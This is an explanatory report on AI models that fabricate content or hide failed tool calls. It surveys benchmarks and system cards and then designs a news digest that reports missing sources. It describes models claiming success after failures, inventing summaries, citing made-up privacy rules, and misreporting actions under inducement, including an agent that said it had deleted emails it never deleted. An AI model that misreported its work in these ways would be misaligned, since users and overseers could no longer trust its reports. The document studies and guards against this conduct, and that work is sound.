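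The model might also fill in details that the opening omits, such as the margin of the vote. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the retrieved text lacked enough information. The models also answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases, which makes unsupported answers harder to detect. An editor who checks a few guessed details and finds them right may trust the others.

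The September study's low rate for cut-off replies probably doesn't carry over to news summaries, because each of its questions asked for one exact value. A request for the vote margin would also make it clear that a paywall preview is incomplete, but a request for a summary would not, because a model can summarise any two sentences. A digest is therefore closer to the revenue task, in which the agent had enough data to produce a total but not the right one.

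A line such as "Subscribe to continue reading" could alert the model, but the script may remove it along with the menus and advertising. The page can also contain a more reliable sign in code that readers don't see. Google's *Structured data for subscription and paywalled content (CreativeWork)* explains how publishers can label a paywalled article there by setting a field called "isAccessibleForFree" to false. The label can also name the part of the page that holds the restricted text.

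A script could read this label before it strips out the code. If the restricted part is missing or empty, the script can add a note that the model is receiving only the opening, much as Jeffries' corrected message disclosed that the list was incomplete. The label alone does not show that the text is incomplete, because it also appears when a subscriber's script has received the full article. A missing label does not prove that the text is complete either, since not every publisher will have added one.

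## Failures reported as successes or as policy refusals

A script can send the model an explicit message that an article did not load, but the reader learns of the failure only if the model reports it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (September 2026) measures how often models report such failures and tests a reply format that makes them much more likely to do so.

### A hundred visible failures

Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks consists of a user's request and a record of a failed tool call. The model can't retry the tool or choose another one, so it only has to write the reply. There are 20 tasks for each of five problems: a source the tool couldn't retrieve, a missing attachment, a crashed program, denied permission, and outdated data.

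The researchers looked for two kinds of error. A false success is an unsupported claim that an action, a check or the whole task succeeded, such as "I verified the page" after the page timed out. A fabricated detail is specific content, such as a figure or a quotation, that depends on evidence the model never received. In a news digest, "I read the council report" would be a false success, and "the budget passed by nine votes to six" would be a fabricated detail. The researchers also recorded whether each reply was useful, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every task. A useful reply to a blocked task might ask the user to upload the file again.

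Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and human annotators scored all 3,600 replies. The plain prompt asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The transparency instruction also told the model to avoid unsupported claims of access or completion, disclose the problem and suggest a next step. The evidence contract required a reply with four labelled fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION.

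| Outcome | Plain prompt | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

For an article that would not open, a reply under the contract could look like this:

- STATUS: Failed. I have not read the article, so there is no summary.
- EVIDENCE: The request for the page timed out. I have only the headline, "Council approves budget".
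- LIMITATION: I cannot confirm the headline or say how anyone voted.
- NEXT ACTION: Fetch the page again, or look for another outlet's report.

Here the model has to list that headline as the only thing it received, whereas in ordinary prose it could stretch the headline into three sentences.

The transparency instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut false successes from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3, an open model from NVIDIA. With the contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%. A developer who only adds "be open about failures" to a prompt would therefore need to test it on the model they are using.

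The contract changes the wording, the rules and the layout at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. As with the one-line status declaration, the model has to commit to a status before it writes anything else. The annotators weren't told which instructions a model had received, but the four labels would have shown them which replies used the contract. The researchers report no second round of scoring to check the first.

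As in the test of the status line, every tool in the benchmark had failed, so the results can't show how often the contract would cause false alarms. The rise in useful responses doesn't show this either, because "useful" here means useful after a failure. Some replies counted as useful despite containing a fabricated detail, since the two rates under the plain prompt add up to more than 100%.

### Why models hide an error they can see

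The 22.8% seems to conflict with *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, in which declared errors led to almost no dishonest responses, but the users' requests explain most of the difference. Only 20 of the 100 tasks in *Failure-Transparent Agents* had neutral wording. The other 80 were split evenly among users who expected an answer, were in a hurry, forced a choice or wanted the failure concealed.

This breakdown covers the first three models tested: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3. Under the plain prompt, 102 of 120 replies to the forced-choice tasks (85.0%) were false successes. The three models produced 171 false successes in total. Rates for neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks were near zero, so most of the other 69 must have come from the 120 replies to users who wanted the failure concealed. The near-zero rate for neutral tasks agrees with the earlier result, which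 also came from plain requests.

However, each kind of request came with its own tasks, so some of the 85.0% may reflect the subject matter. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, avoided this problem by writing two versions of each task that differed only in whether they gave the model a reason to deceive. In the tasks that involved reporting on tool use, that reason increased deception in all nine models tested, including from 4.5% to 45.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 11.1% to 36.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. These are not rates of concealed errors, because only some of the tasks contained a tool failure, though every failure came with an explicit error message.

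Among the inducements, the prospect of a reward produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while deadlines and threats produced the least in seven. This fits the near-zero rate for urgent requests. A line such as "readers rate complete digests more highly" in a digest's prompt might therefore do more harm than "this must go out at seven".

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never responded dishonestly to a declared error under the ordinary company prompt, did much worse under pressure in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which asked seven models to judge pain from a speech transcript that contained no information about it. Six of the models seemed to do very well when asked politely. When pressured, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident invented scores. Yet Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of false success in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, at 6.0%, so a model's resistance in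 one test does not reliably predict its resistance in another.

Claude Opus 5 shows the same inconsistency. Xu and colleagues found deception in 36.0% of its tool-use tasks when there was an inducement. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated everyday apps, found no deception by Opus 5 in 472 runs under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in that test, at 24.8%. In one run, it used up its quota of email searches and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

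Errors can also go unreported without deliberate pressure from the user. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, disabled the tools that agents needed to read a file. Across 11 models, an average of 62.5% of replies gave an answer without reporting the failure. Many of these tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which effectively forced the agents to choose an answer.

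The researchers then removed the format requirement for three models. The share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. These figures also include tasks in which the file opened but didn't contain the answer. The format requirement evidently accounts for much of the problem, but many failures still went unreported without it, at least in models from 2025.

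### Forms without a blank

A news digest's user is unlikely to demand that it hide a failure, but the digest may well have a fixed format. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how much the format alone matters. For one set of inputs, thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply.

Given the same information each time, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in required fields, including one for sentiment. It never invented one when the form also offered the value "insufficient evidence".

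That option is a simple form of null output, and it didn't work for every model. Even with it available, the nine open models invented reactions in 60–100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. When the form lacked the option, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete it in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation in prose instead. A script expecting fixed fields would probably crash on such a reply, which would make the failure easier for the developer to notice.

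Whether the model invented content also depended on the type of field. In another set of inputs, a support ticket noted a customer's call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, since it could write "no quote available" in that field. A digest that requires a topic, a tone or a yes-or-no entry for "vote passed" may therefore contain invented entries in those fields, even if the model writes in the summary that the article is missing.

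Usman also ran the control that *Failure-Transparent Agents* lacks, in which the transcript was present. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were not just general caution.

When a field was required, an instruction not to guess made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tested, although with only ten trials each. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Warning the models about such questions reduced the number of wrong choices, but every model still made some.

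A model may also invent content when the prompt allows an empty answer but doesn't say how to give one. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to list pieces of evidence when there were none to find. The model invented an average of 7.4 when the prompt asked for one to ten, and 5.3 when it asked for zero to ten. Once the prompt also gave explicit words for declining, 99 of 100 runs listed nothing. By the same logic, asking for a digest of "up to five stories" may not be enough, and the prompt should also specify what to write when there are none.

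### When "none found" counts as fabrication

Singh found that 56.6% of valid responses to undeclared failures were fabrications. This figure needs careful comparison with the other rates because studies use similar names for different things. For example, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) also measures "false success", but defines it as a claim of completion that the system's state contradicts, and reports it as a share of failed tasks.

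| Study | Kind of failure | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure-Transparent Agents* | Declared | An unsupported claim of success | 22.8% of replies |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Undeclared | A value given without a warning, or a false excuse | 18.8% of replies |
| Singh | Undeclared | Invented data, or missing data treated as a real result | 56.6% of valid replies |
| Advani | Any failed task | A claim of completion that the system's state contradicts | 3–48% of failures, depending on the subject, in one of two benchmarks |

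Singh's rate is the highest partly because "none" is a plausible answer to several of the questions, such as whether a customer had any returns last year. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also counts treating missing data as "none", but it asks for exact values such as a balance, for which "none" is an odd answer.

Counting such answers doesn't explain the whole rate, however. The two GPT models fabricated most often when the tool returned only a meaningless code, "errorcode_x74", which doesn't suggest that a search had run and found nothing.

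The figure also leaves out 84 of the 480 runs, most of which hit a limit on repeated steps. All but three of the 84 came from the two Llama models. If none of the 84 counts as a fabrication, the rate falls to 46.7%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate among valid responses, at 74.6%, but that figure is the least certain because it excludes almost half of the model's runs.

A news digest entry that reads "no council news today" after a feed has broken is a fabrication of the "none found" kind. It contains no invented names or numbers, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

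### Invented policies

In April 2025, users of the coding assistant Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that customers who wrote to support received an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. A co-founder apologised and said the company was investigating a bug. By then, some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

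Nobody outside the company knows what the bot had looked up, if anything, so we can't tell whether a failed tool made the bot invent the policy. The case does show how a false reason can do harm, since customers who mistake a bug for a policy may stop reporting it.

In Singh's experiment, unfaithful refusals rose from one in 396 valid responses to 15 in 380 when the prompt told the model to prioritise privacy and not to share confidential information. A human annotator who could not see the AI judge's labels agreed with the judge on 15 of these 16 cases.

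These refusals averaged 3.95%, but nine of the 15 involved the medical-records tool. The rest involved contracts, user profiles and staff records, and none involved bank transactions or stock levels. With two questions, four models and four types of failure, the medical tool had at most 32 runs, so more than a quarter of them ended in an invented restriction. In one, the reply to a request for a patient's allergy history cited "privacy and security protocols".

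Both the safety language and the subject therefore seem to matter. When a tool returns nothing, the model can use the safety language in its instructions to explain the missing data, and it does so where that explanation sounds believable. Singh considers these restrictions invented because no rule covered the particular records. That is slightly harsh, since the prompt prohibited sharing confidential information and medical records are usually confidential. The replies were still misleading, because the tool had returned nothing to withhold.

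A digest with a similar privacy instruction might be most likely to give false reasons when stories about crime, health or children are missing. If the digest needs the instruction for other reasons, telling the model to mention a restriction only when the tool's reply reports one would be better than removing the instruction, though Singh did not test this.

Other instructions can affect these refusals. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the neutral prompt led to 12 unfaithful refusals and 58 fabrications among 688 responses. Adding the instruction to rely on the tool's value reduced the unfaithful refusals to one but raised the fabrications to 96, so counting only the refusals would make the instruction look like an improvement.

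A true refusal can also look unfaithful. In the same study, a human annotator checked ten replies to questions outside the tool's scope that the AI judge had labelled as false excuses, and confirmed none of the labels.

News sites pose the same difficulty, because many restrict automated access. "The publisher does not allow automated access to this article" is an honest failure report if the fetch tool returned "url_not_allowed", but an unfaithful refusal if the request timed out. A reader needs the fetch result to tell which it is.

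## Tests by AI companies in which the input is removed

Many of the models in these experiments are small, cheap or more than a year old, so the results may not apply to newer ones. Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it invents missing inputs, and they publish results in system cards, documents that describe the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported large improvements since 2025, although one of Anthropic's 2026 models did worse than its predecessors. The companies choose which tests to publish and can drop one at any time, which makes trends hard to follow.

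### Anthropic's thousand prompts

Anthropic's test has two sets of 500 prompts. In the tool prompts, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for this and nobody has told it that it has one. The missing-item prompts refer to something that isn't there, such as a forgotten attachment, an earlier conversation that never happened, or an unfilled slot in a template. The honest response is to point out what is missing and, where useful, suggest a workaround.

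The missing-item prompts are the closest to a news digest. A digest script usually has a fixed prompt with a slot for the article's text, and the slot stays empty if fetching returns nothing. The tool prompts are more like Willison's 2023 test, in which ChatGPT could not open the page.

Anthropic used this test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, Anthropic's chart shows that 84.8% of the model's responses to the tool prompts and 93.8% to the missing-item prompts contained no hallucination. Anthropic confirmed this reading in a later card, which lists the scores as 85% and 94%.

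The guide also gives a score of 26.0% on the tool prompts for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but doesn't mention that Anthropic deliberately chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. This selection lowered the model's score, so the figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 invented results for three-quarters of such requests in ordinary use, and the rise from 26% to 85% exaggerates the improvement.

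Some of the improvement is probably real, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 35.1% and Anthropic had not used it to select the prompts. This evidence is imperfect, since closely related models are likely to fail on similar prompts. The best earlier model on the tool prompts was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 61.8%.

Anthropic also read the transcripts and found that earlier models had often written a fake tool call followed by a fake result, as if a database had replied. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview "consistently" stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run. "Consistently" is a slight overstatement, because the model scored 84.8% and hallucinated on 76 prompts. Fake tool calls could also mislead a developer who reads a digest's transcript to check that the search ran, though the program's own log would not contain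 them.

In June 2026 Anthropic published scores for four models, listed here from oldest to newest:

| Model | Tool prompts without hallucination | Missing-item prompts without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

With 500 prompts in each set, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The gap on the missing-item prompts is too large for that. Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, hallucinated on about 90 of them, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview.

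Anthropic attributes the fabrication to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, even when the prompt lacks something essential. On factual questions without web access, this inclination helped it give more correct answers than Opus 4.8, but it also gave more incorrect ones on three of the four benchmarks. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of finished models that differ in many other ways.

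If the 82% carried over to a digest, the model would invent a summary for roughly one in six empty articles. The true rate could be lower, since Anthropic chose difficult prompts, or higher, since a digest's prompt often contains a headline the model can build on.

### From a fixed test to an audit

The next two major system cards, for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, report a score for "input hallucination", which Anthropic defines as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. Neither card lists the 500-prompt sets among its tests.

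The score comes from an automated audit. One AI model, the investigator, tests the target model in a simulated situation, for instance by playing the user and making up tool results. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic ran about 3,200 of these sessions for Opus 5 and found a slight rise in input hallucination that could be due to chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, showed significantly less input hallucination than previous models in about 4,100 sessions.

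These scores can't be added to the table above. The judge scores nearly every session for input hallucination, whatever its subject, so the average depends heavily on which situations Anthropic included. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The September result suggests improvement, but it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 would invent content to fill an empty slot.

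The choice of judge is another weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Mythos 5, which had the lowest score on the missing-item prompts, judged the audits of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But finding a fabrication in another model's transcript is probably easier than avoiding one, so the choice of judge casts more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its existence.

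The September results also complicate Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions even less often than Mythos 5, yet it hallucinated inputs less. The two measures are different, but a model can evidently decline fewer questions without inventing more inputs.

Separately, Anthropic used a classifier during training to flag episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

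Models still invent inputs in real use. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model made up a named user and a message from them, "well done Claude!", and reset the count. Anthropic groups this with other erratic behaviour that it found in fewer than 0.001% of the responses it monitored. In its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic also found the model "fabricating missing inputs rather than flagging discrepancies".

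A good score on Anthropic's tool prompts, in which the model has no tool, doesn't rule out failures with a real one. Opus 4.7 scored 89%, but *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on its system card, mentions an example in which the model fabricated an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, reports the best audit scores of any model to date. These scores cover the whole audit, which includes behaviors as different as fraud and flattery, so they are weak evidence about missing inputs in particular.

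### Missing images and broken tools at OpenAI

OpenAI addressed the problem in training as well as in testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's earlier reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, would make up information when a browsing tool was unreliable and answer questions about images they had never received. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, tasks it could not complete. The company disabled tools or made them return error codes, removed important content from users' requests, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

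OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. It counted a response as deceptive if the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

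The drop on the missing-image test is very large. OpenAI deleted every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in research papers. To answer honestly, a model only had to say that there was no chart, but o3 usually didn't. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the prompts and the definitions of failure differ.

OpenAI tested the model on the same kinds of failure it had used in training, so the results show that the training worked but not how well it extends to unfamiliar failures. The broken tools OpenAI describes using in training were switched off or returned error codes, so the training may help less when a tool fails without an explicit signal.

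OpenAI also reports these tests only for gpt-5-thinking, although GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined that model with a faster one that answered most questions. In Bridgman and Owen's audit, the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote false accounts of about half the news events it could not have known about. All these results predate GPT-6, so they are a baseline for tracking a trend and do not describe OpenAI's current models.

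OpenAI also looked for deception in a large sample of conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On conversations that OpenAI had labelled, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases, and 81% of its flags were correct.

The newer model did worse in one category, leaving out sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant source to cite. For a news digest, leaving the source out is much better than inventing one, so omitting fewer sources isn't necessarily an improvement.

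### Why guessing can earn a better score

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Most prominent benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Under this scoring, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while declining always scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses will rank higher than the one that declines. Developers use scores like these as rewards during training and to decide which version of a model is best.

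If a benchmark deducts k points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is greater than zero only when p > k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with nine. The paper proposes stating the penalty in each benchmark's instructions so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

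Anthropic's factual tests already penalize each wrong answer by one point, since their net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 had almost the same net score as Mythos 5 on one of these tests but declined less often. If its other answers were equally good, its additional answers must have been wrong about as often as they were right. That doesn't lower the net score, but an editor would probably not accept a digest whose extra items were wrong half the time, and would want a much higher penalty.

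### Reasoning training and the willingness to decline

Training a model to reason can make fabrication worse. Developers often use problems that have a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, and reward the model for reaching it. Training only on solvable problems does little to teach a model that some have no solution.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that are unanswerable, rest on a false premise or lack necessary information. Some are ordinary mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed the facts needed to solve them. Training models to reason reduced their ability to decline such questions by 24% on average, and using a larger model helped little.

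OpenAI reports that o3 declined 44% of the AbstentionBench questions that called for a refusal, and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%. This shows that a newer reasoning model can decline more often than its predecessor, but because both are reasoning models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking specifically to admit when content was missing, and deceptive responses to chart questions with missing images fell by 78 percentage points. On AbstentionBench, which covers a broader range of questions, recall rose by only nine points, and the model still failed to decline nearly half the time when it should have. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to recognise particular situations much more than its general ability to identify questions it cannot answer.

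The AbstentionBench result is compatible with the Carnegie Mellon finding that agents fabricated more when the researchers removed their written reasoning. The Carnegie Mellon experiment changed what an already trained model could write before it acted, while AbstentionBench compared models with different training. Writing out its reasoning can help a model detect missing information even if its training has made it less likely to decline.

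### From exam questions to missing articles

The scoring argument explains why a model might guess at a fact it doesn't know, but a missing article is a different situation. In its June card, Anthropic treats wrong facts as a problem with how the model judges its own knowledge, and invented tools or attachments as a problem with how it understands its own situation.

A model can often guess one fact correctly, but rarely a whole summary. If an invented summary of the council vote contains five details, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. With a perfect grader that required every detail to be correct, a penalty of a tenth of a point for a wrong summary would make declining the better choice. Strict exam scoring therefore gives a model little reason to invent summaries.

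The argument probably applies best when graders are imperfect, as real ones are. A person or model that grades a summary without seeing the article can judge only whether it reads well and sounds likely. The p in the formula then stands for the chance that the grader accepts the summary rather than the chance that it is true. If the grader accepts 80% of invented summaries, a model gains on average by guessing if the penalty is below four points. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI notes that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

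Penalising false statements also isn't enough when training a model to write digests, because a lucky guess would still earn full marks. If the model guessed from the headline that the council had approved its budget, and this was true, an exam would count the answer as correct even though the model had no article to summarise. When the article is missing, training would have to reward only an honest report of the failure, even if an invented summary happened to be true.

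OpenAI's training on removed inputs roughly followed this principle. Training a model to write digests would also require examples in which the article did arrive, with a penalty for claiming it hadn't. The published missing-input tests, like the test of the status line, include no such examples, so they can't detect false alarms.

Even well-designed scoring works only if the model detects that input is missing. The agent that totalled half the rows may have been completely confident, in which case no confidence threshold would have stopped it from answering.

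## A news digest that reports its own missing sources

In a summarising pipeline, ordinary code can often detect a missing article before the model runs. The script that fetches a page has its status code, final address, length and date, whereas the model usually receives only the extracted text. The morning digest below uses that extra information. It combines measures that researchers have tested on agents with others that none of the studies described here tested.

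### Five feeds on one morning

Just before seven on a Thursday, a script checks the feeds of a local newspaper, a regional newspaper, the council's press office, a public broadcaster and a business news site. It gives each feed one of four states:

- OK: the feed listed at least one new article, and the full text of every new article arrived.
- NOTHING NEW: the feed loaded and listed earlier articles, but none newer than the last successful check.
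- PARTIAL: some usable text arrived, but the script can tell that some is missing.
- FAILED: the feed did not load, or it listed new articles but no usable text arrived for any of them.

| Feed | Server's reply | What the script found | State | Text for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 200 (success) | One new article of 640 words | OK | The full article |
| Regional newspaper | 200 (success) | Two new articles, one of 480 words and one of 55 words with a paywall label | PARTIAL | Both, with the short one marked "opening only" |
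| Council press office | 200 (success) | 20 entries, the latest from Tuesday at 16:00 | NOTHING NEW | None |
| Public broadcaster | None | Three attempts, each timed out after 30 seconds | FAILED | None |
| Business news site | 200 (success) | One new entry, but its page held 90 words about cookies | FAILED | None |

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that agents fabricate more often from incomplete data than after an empty result or a denial, so PARTIAL needs its own state.

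The model receives three texts and writes three items. The script adds the links, the dates and the lines about the other sources, so the reader gets something like this:

> Thursday, 7:00. We have three stories today and could not read two of our five sources.
>
> Council passes £40 million budget. Councillors approved it by 14 votes to 9 on Wednesday evening. Library hours will stay the same. (Local newspaper, Wednesday 21:40)
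>
> Station Road bridge to close for six weeks. Engineers found cracks in two supports. Buses will use Mill Lane from Monday. (Regional newspaper, Wednesday 18:05)
>
> Two primary schools may merge. The county has proposed joining them next September. (Regional newspaper, Thursday 05:30. We could read only the opening of this article.)
>
> The council press office has published nothing new since Tuesday 16:00.
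>
> We could not read the public broadcaster, which did not reply after three attempts, or the business news site, which sent a cookie notice instead of the article "Brewery to cut 40 jobs".

The brewery headline appears because the feed delivered it. The model never receives the headline, so it can't expand it into three sentences about redundancy pay. The reader can open the linked article in a browser.

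The script counts articles as new if they were published since the last successful check in its record, not the last attempt. If the broadcaster's feed works again on Friday, the script will pick up Thursday's articles too, as long as the feed still lists them. If it counted from the last attempt, it would skip them without reporting an error.

### Checks before the model runs

The length check counts the words left after the script removes menus and advertising. It catches consent pages, "enable JavaScript" notices and many paywall previews. A fixed minimum would also reject genuine short news items, so it is better to compare each page with that feed's usual length and run further checks on short ones.

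The date check compares the date on the page with the one in the feed. This guards against using an old stored copy, or last year's budget vote in place of this year's. It would also have caught the items from 2022 and 2023 in ChatGPT's scheduled digests, if they came from real pages with dates.

The script checks the type of page by looking for the feed's headline in the text and comparing the page's final address with the one it requested. The consent page fails the headline check because it doesn't contain the brewery headline. A homepage that replaces a deleted story might well contain the headline, but it usually has a different address. Some servers send the homepage under the old address, so the script would need another clue, such as a dozen unrelated headlines on one page. The script also has to read the publisher's paywall label before removing the code that contains the label.

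The prompt could tell the model to make these checks instead, but Kraishan found that such an instruction didn't help agents notice wrong values. His agents also reported problems in trials without an injected fault, though some of those reports were about real errors in the test environment, such as login and balance messages. Still, a model can evidently miss bad data and object to good data. A word count always gives the same result for the same page, and a developer can test it on saved pages before relying on it, but it will not catch a complete, recent article about a different council's vote.

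If no text passes the checks, the script doesn't call the model. This takes one conditional statement and ensures that the model never receives "Summarise this article" followed by a blank. If all five feeds fail, the email still goes out, with five lines explaining why it has no stories.

### Declaring the failure to an agent

In some digests the model chooses which pages to open, so the script can't skip the model when a page can't be fetched. The fetch tool has to return something, and it should return an explicit error.

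The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, has a flag for this purpose. A tool reports a failure by setting "isError" to true in its result and explaining the problem in text, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July revision of its specification. The application running the model should pass these errors on to it. For the business site, the text could be "The site sent a cookie notice instead of the article. No article text arrived."

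Some failures are flagged automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official kit for the TypeScript programming language, the kit turns any exception inside a tool into a flagged result. A timeout normally raises an exception, but a consent page doesn't, so the developer has to run the checks on length, date and page type inside the tool and set the flag when a page fails them. This turns an undeclared failure into a declared one, which *Fabrication After Tool Failure* suggests but did not test.

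A tool can publish a schema for its results, such as one that requires a headline and body text, and its successful results must then match it. The TypeScript kit doesn't check flagged results against the schema, so a tool with nothing to return doesn't have to send a blank headline and body that look like a successful fetch.

This flag differs from a protocol error, which MCP uses when the request itself is faulty. A flagged result counts as a successful exchange, so monitoring software that checks only for protocol errors will miss it, just as a script that checks only for code 200 misses the errors inside Anthropic's replies. A protocol error may never reach the model, because it goes to the application, which isn't required to pass it on.

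*Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal the Model Context Protocol has since adopted, describes what happens when an error never reaches the model. When a user gave only a day and month, the coding assistant Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. It then repeated the rejected request three times because the model could not learn what was wrong. A news search with an outdated year could fail in the same way. Under the new rule, tools report such mistakes with the "isError" flag.

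### Calls to tools that do not exist

A call to an unknown tool is still a protocol error. An agent might call "get_article", for example, when the tool is named "fetch_page". Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, tested whether a clearer reply would stop models from inventing tools.

They used multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which Kraishan also built on, to measure the share of calls that named a nonexistent tool. Their software compared each call with the list of real tools. If it found no match, it prompted the model once more with a structured "tool_not_found" message.

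Models from the open Qwen3 family invented tools in 14 of 973 calls without the message and in none of 945 calls with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate did not fall steadily with model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, invented no tools, the 14-billion model did so in 1.87% of calls, and the 32-billion model invented none. Five Claude models invented none in 2,599 calls, even without the message.

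The message seemed to work just as well without the names of the real tools, with no invented calls in 253 from the 8-billion model. Akash and Gupta conclude that the structure of the reply made the difference. That is plausible, but the evidence is modest, because at the overall Qwen3 rate only about four invented calls would be expected in 253 without any message. They recommend using the message only with models that need it, since Claude had no invented calls to prevent and its results on a strict pass measure slipped in a subset of 60.

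For a news agent, this is an easy way to avoid losing a search because the model used the wrong tool name. But the test counted invented calls, not invented articles, and a model that learns a tool is missing could still write the summary from memory. A clear message also doesn't replace the missing tool. In Kraishan's test, removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery. Agents reached the same end state as in a normal run in 39.9% of those trials, compared with 63.3% when he ran the same task twice without a fault.

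### Fields that may be empty and lists that may be short

The format of the model's reply also needs a way to mark information as missing. In a schema for OpenAI's models, a developer can allow a field to be either text or null, so the model must return the field but can set it to null. Anthropic supports the same method for up to 16 such fields per request. A digest with five separately named story slots, each with four nullable fields, would have 20 and exceed the limit. Putting the stories in a list should avoid this, because the developer defines the four fields only once.

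Some fields should be compulsory. dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, advises developers to require only the fields their program can't work without. Its *Optional fields* warns that making every field compulsory "forces the model to hallucinate values". "Forces" is a little strong, since one model in Usman's experiment refused to complete such a form. In the council digest, the headline could be compulsory and the vote margin nullable.

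dottxt's *Optional vs null* also distinguishes a null field from one that is absent. An absent field means that nobody asked, whereas null means that somebody asked and the answer is unknown. A story about bridge repairs doesn't need a "vote margin" field at all. A council story with a null margin should prompt the script to check whether the article was cut off.

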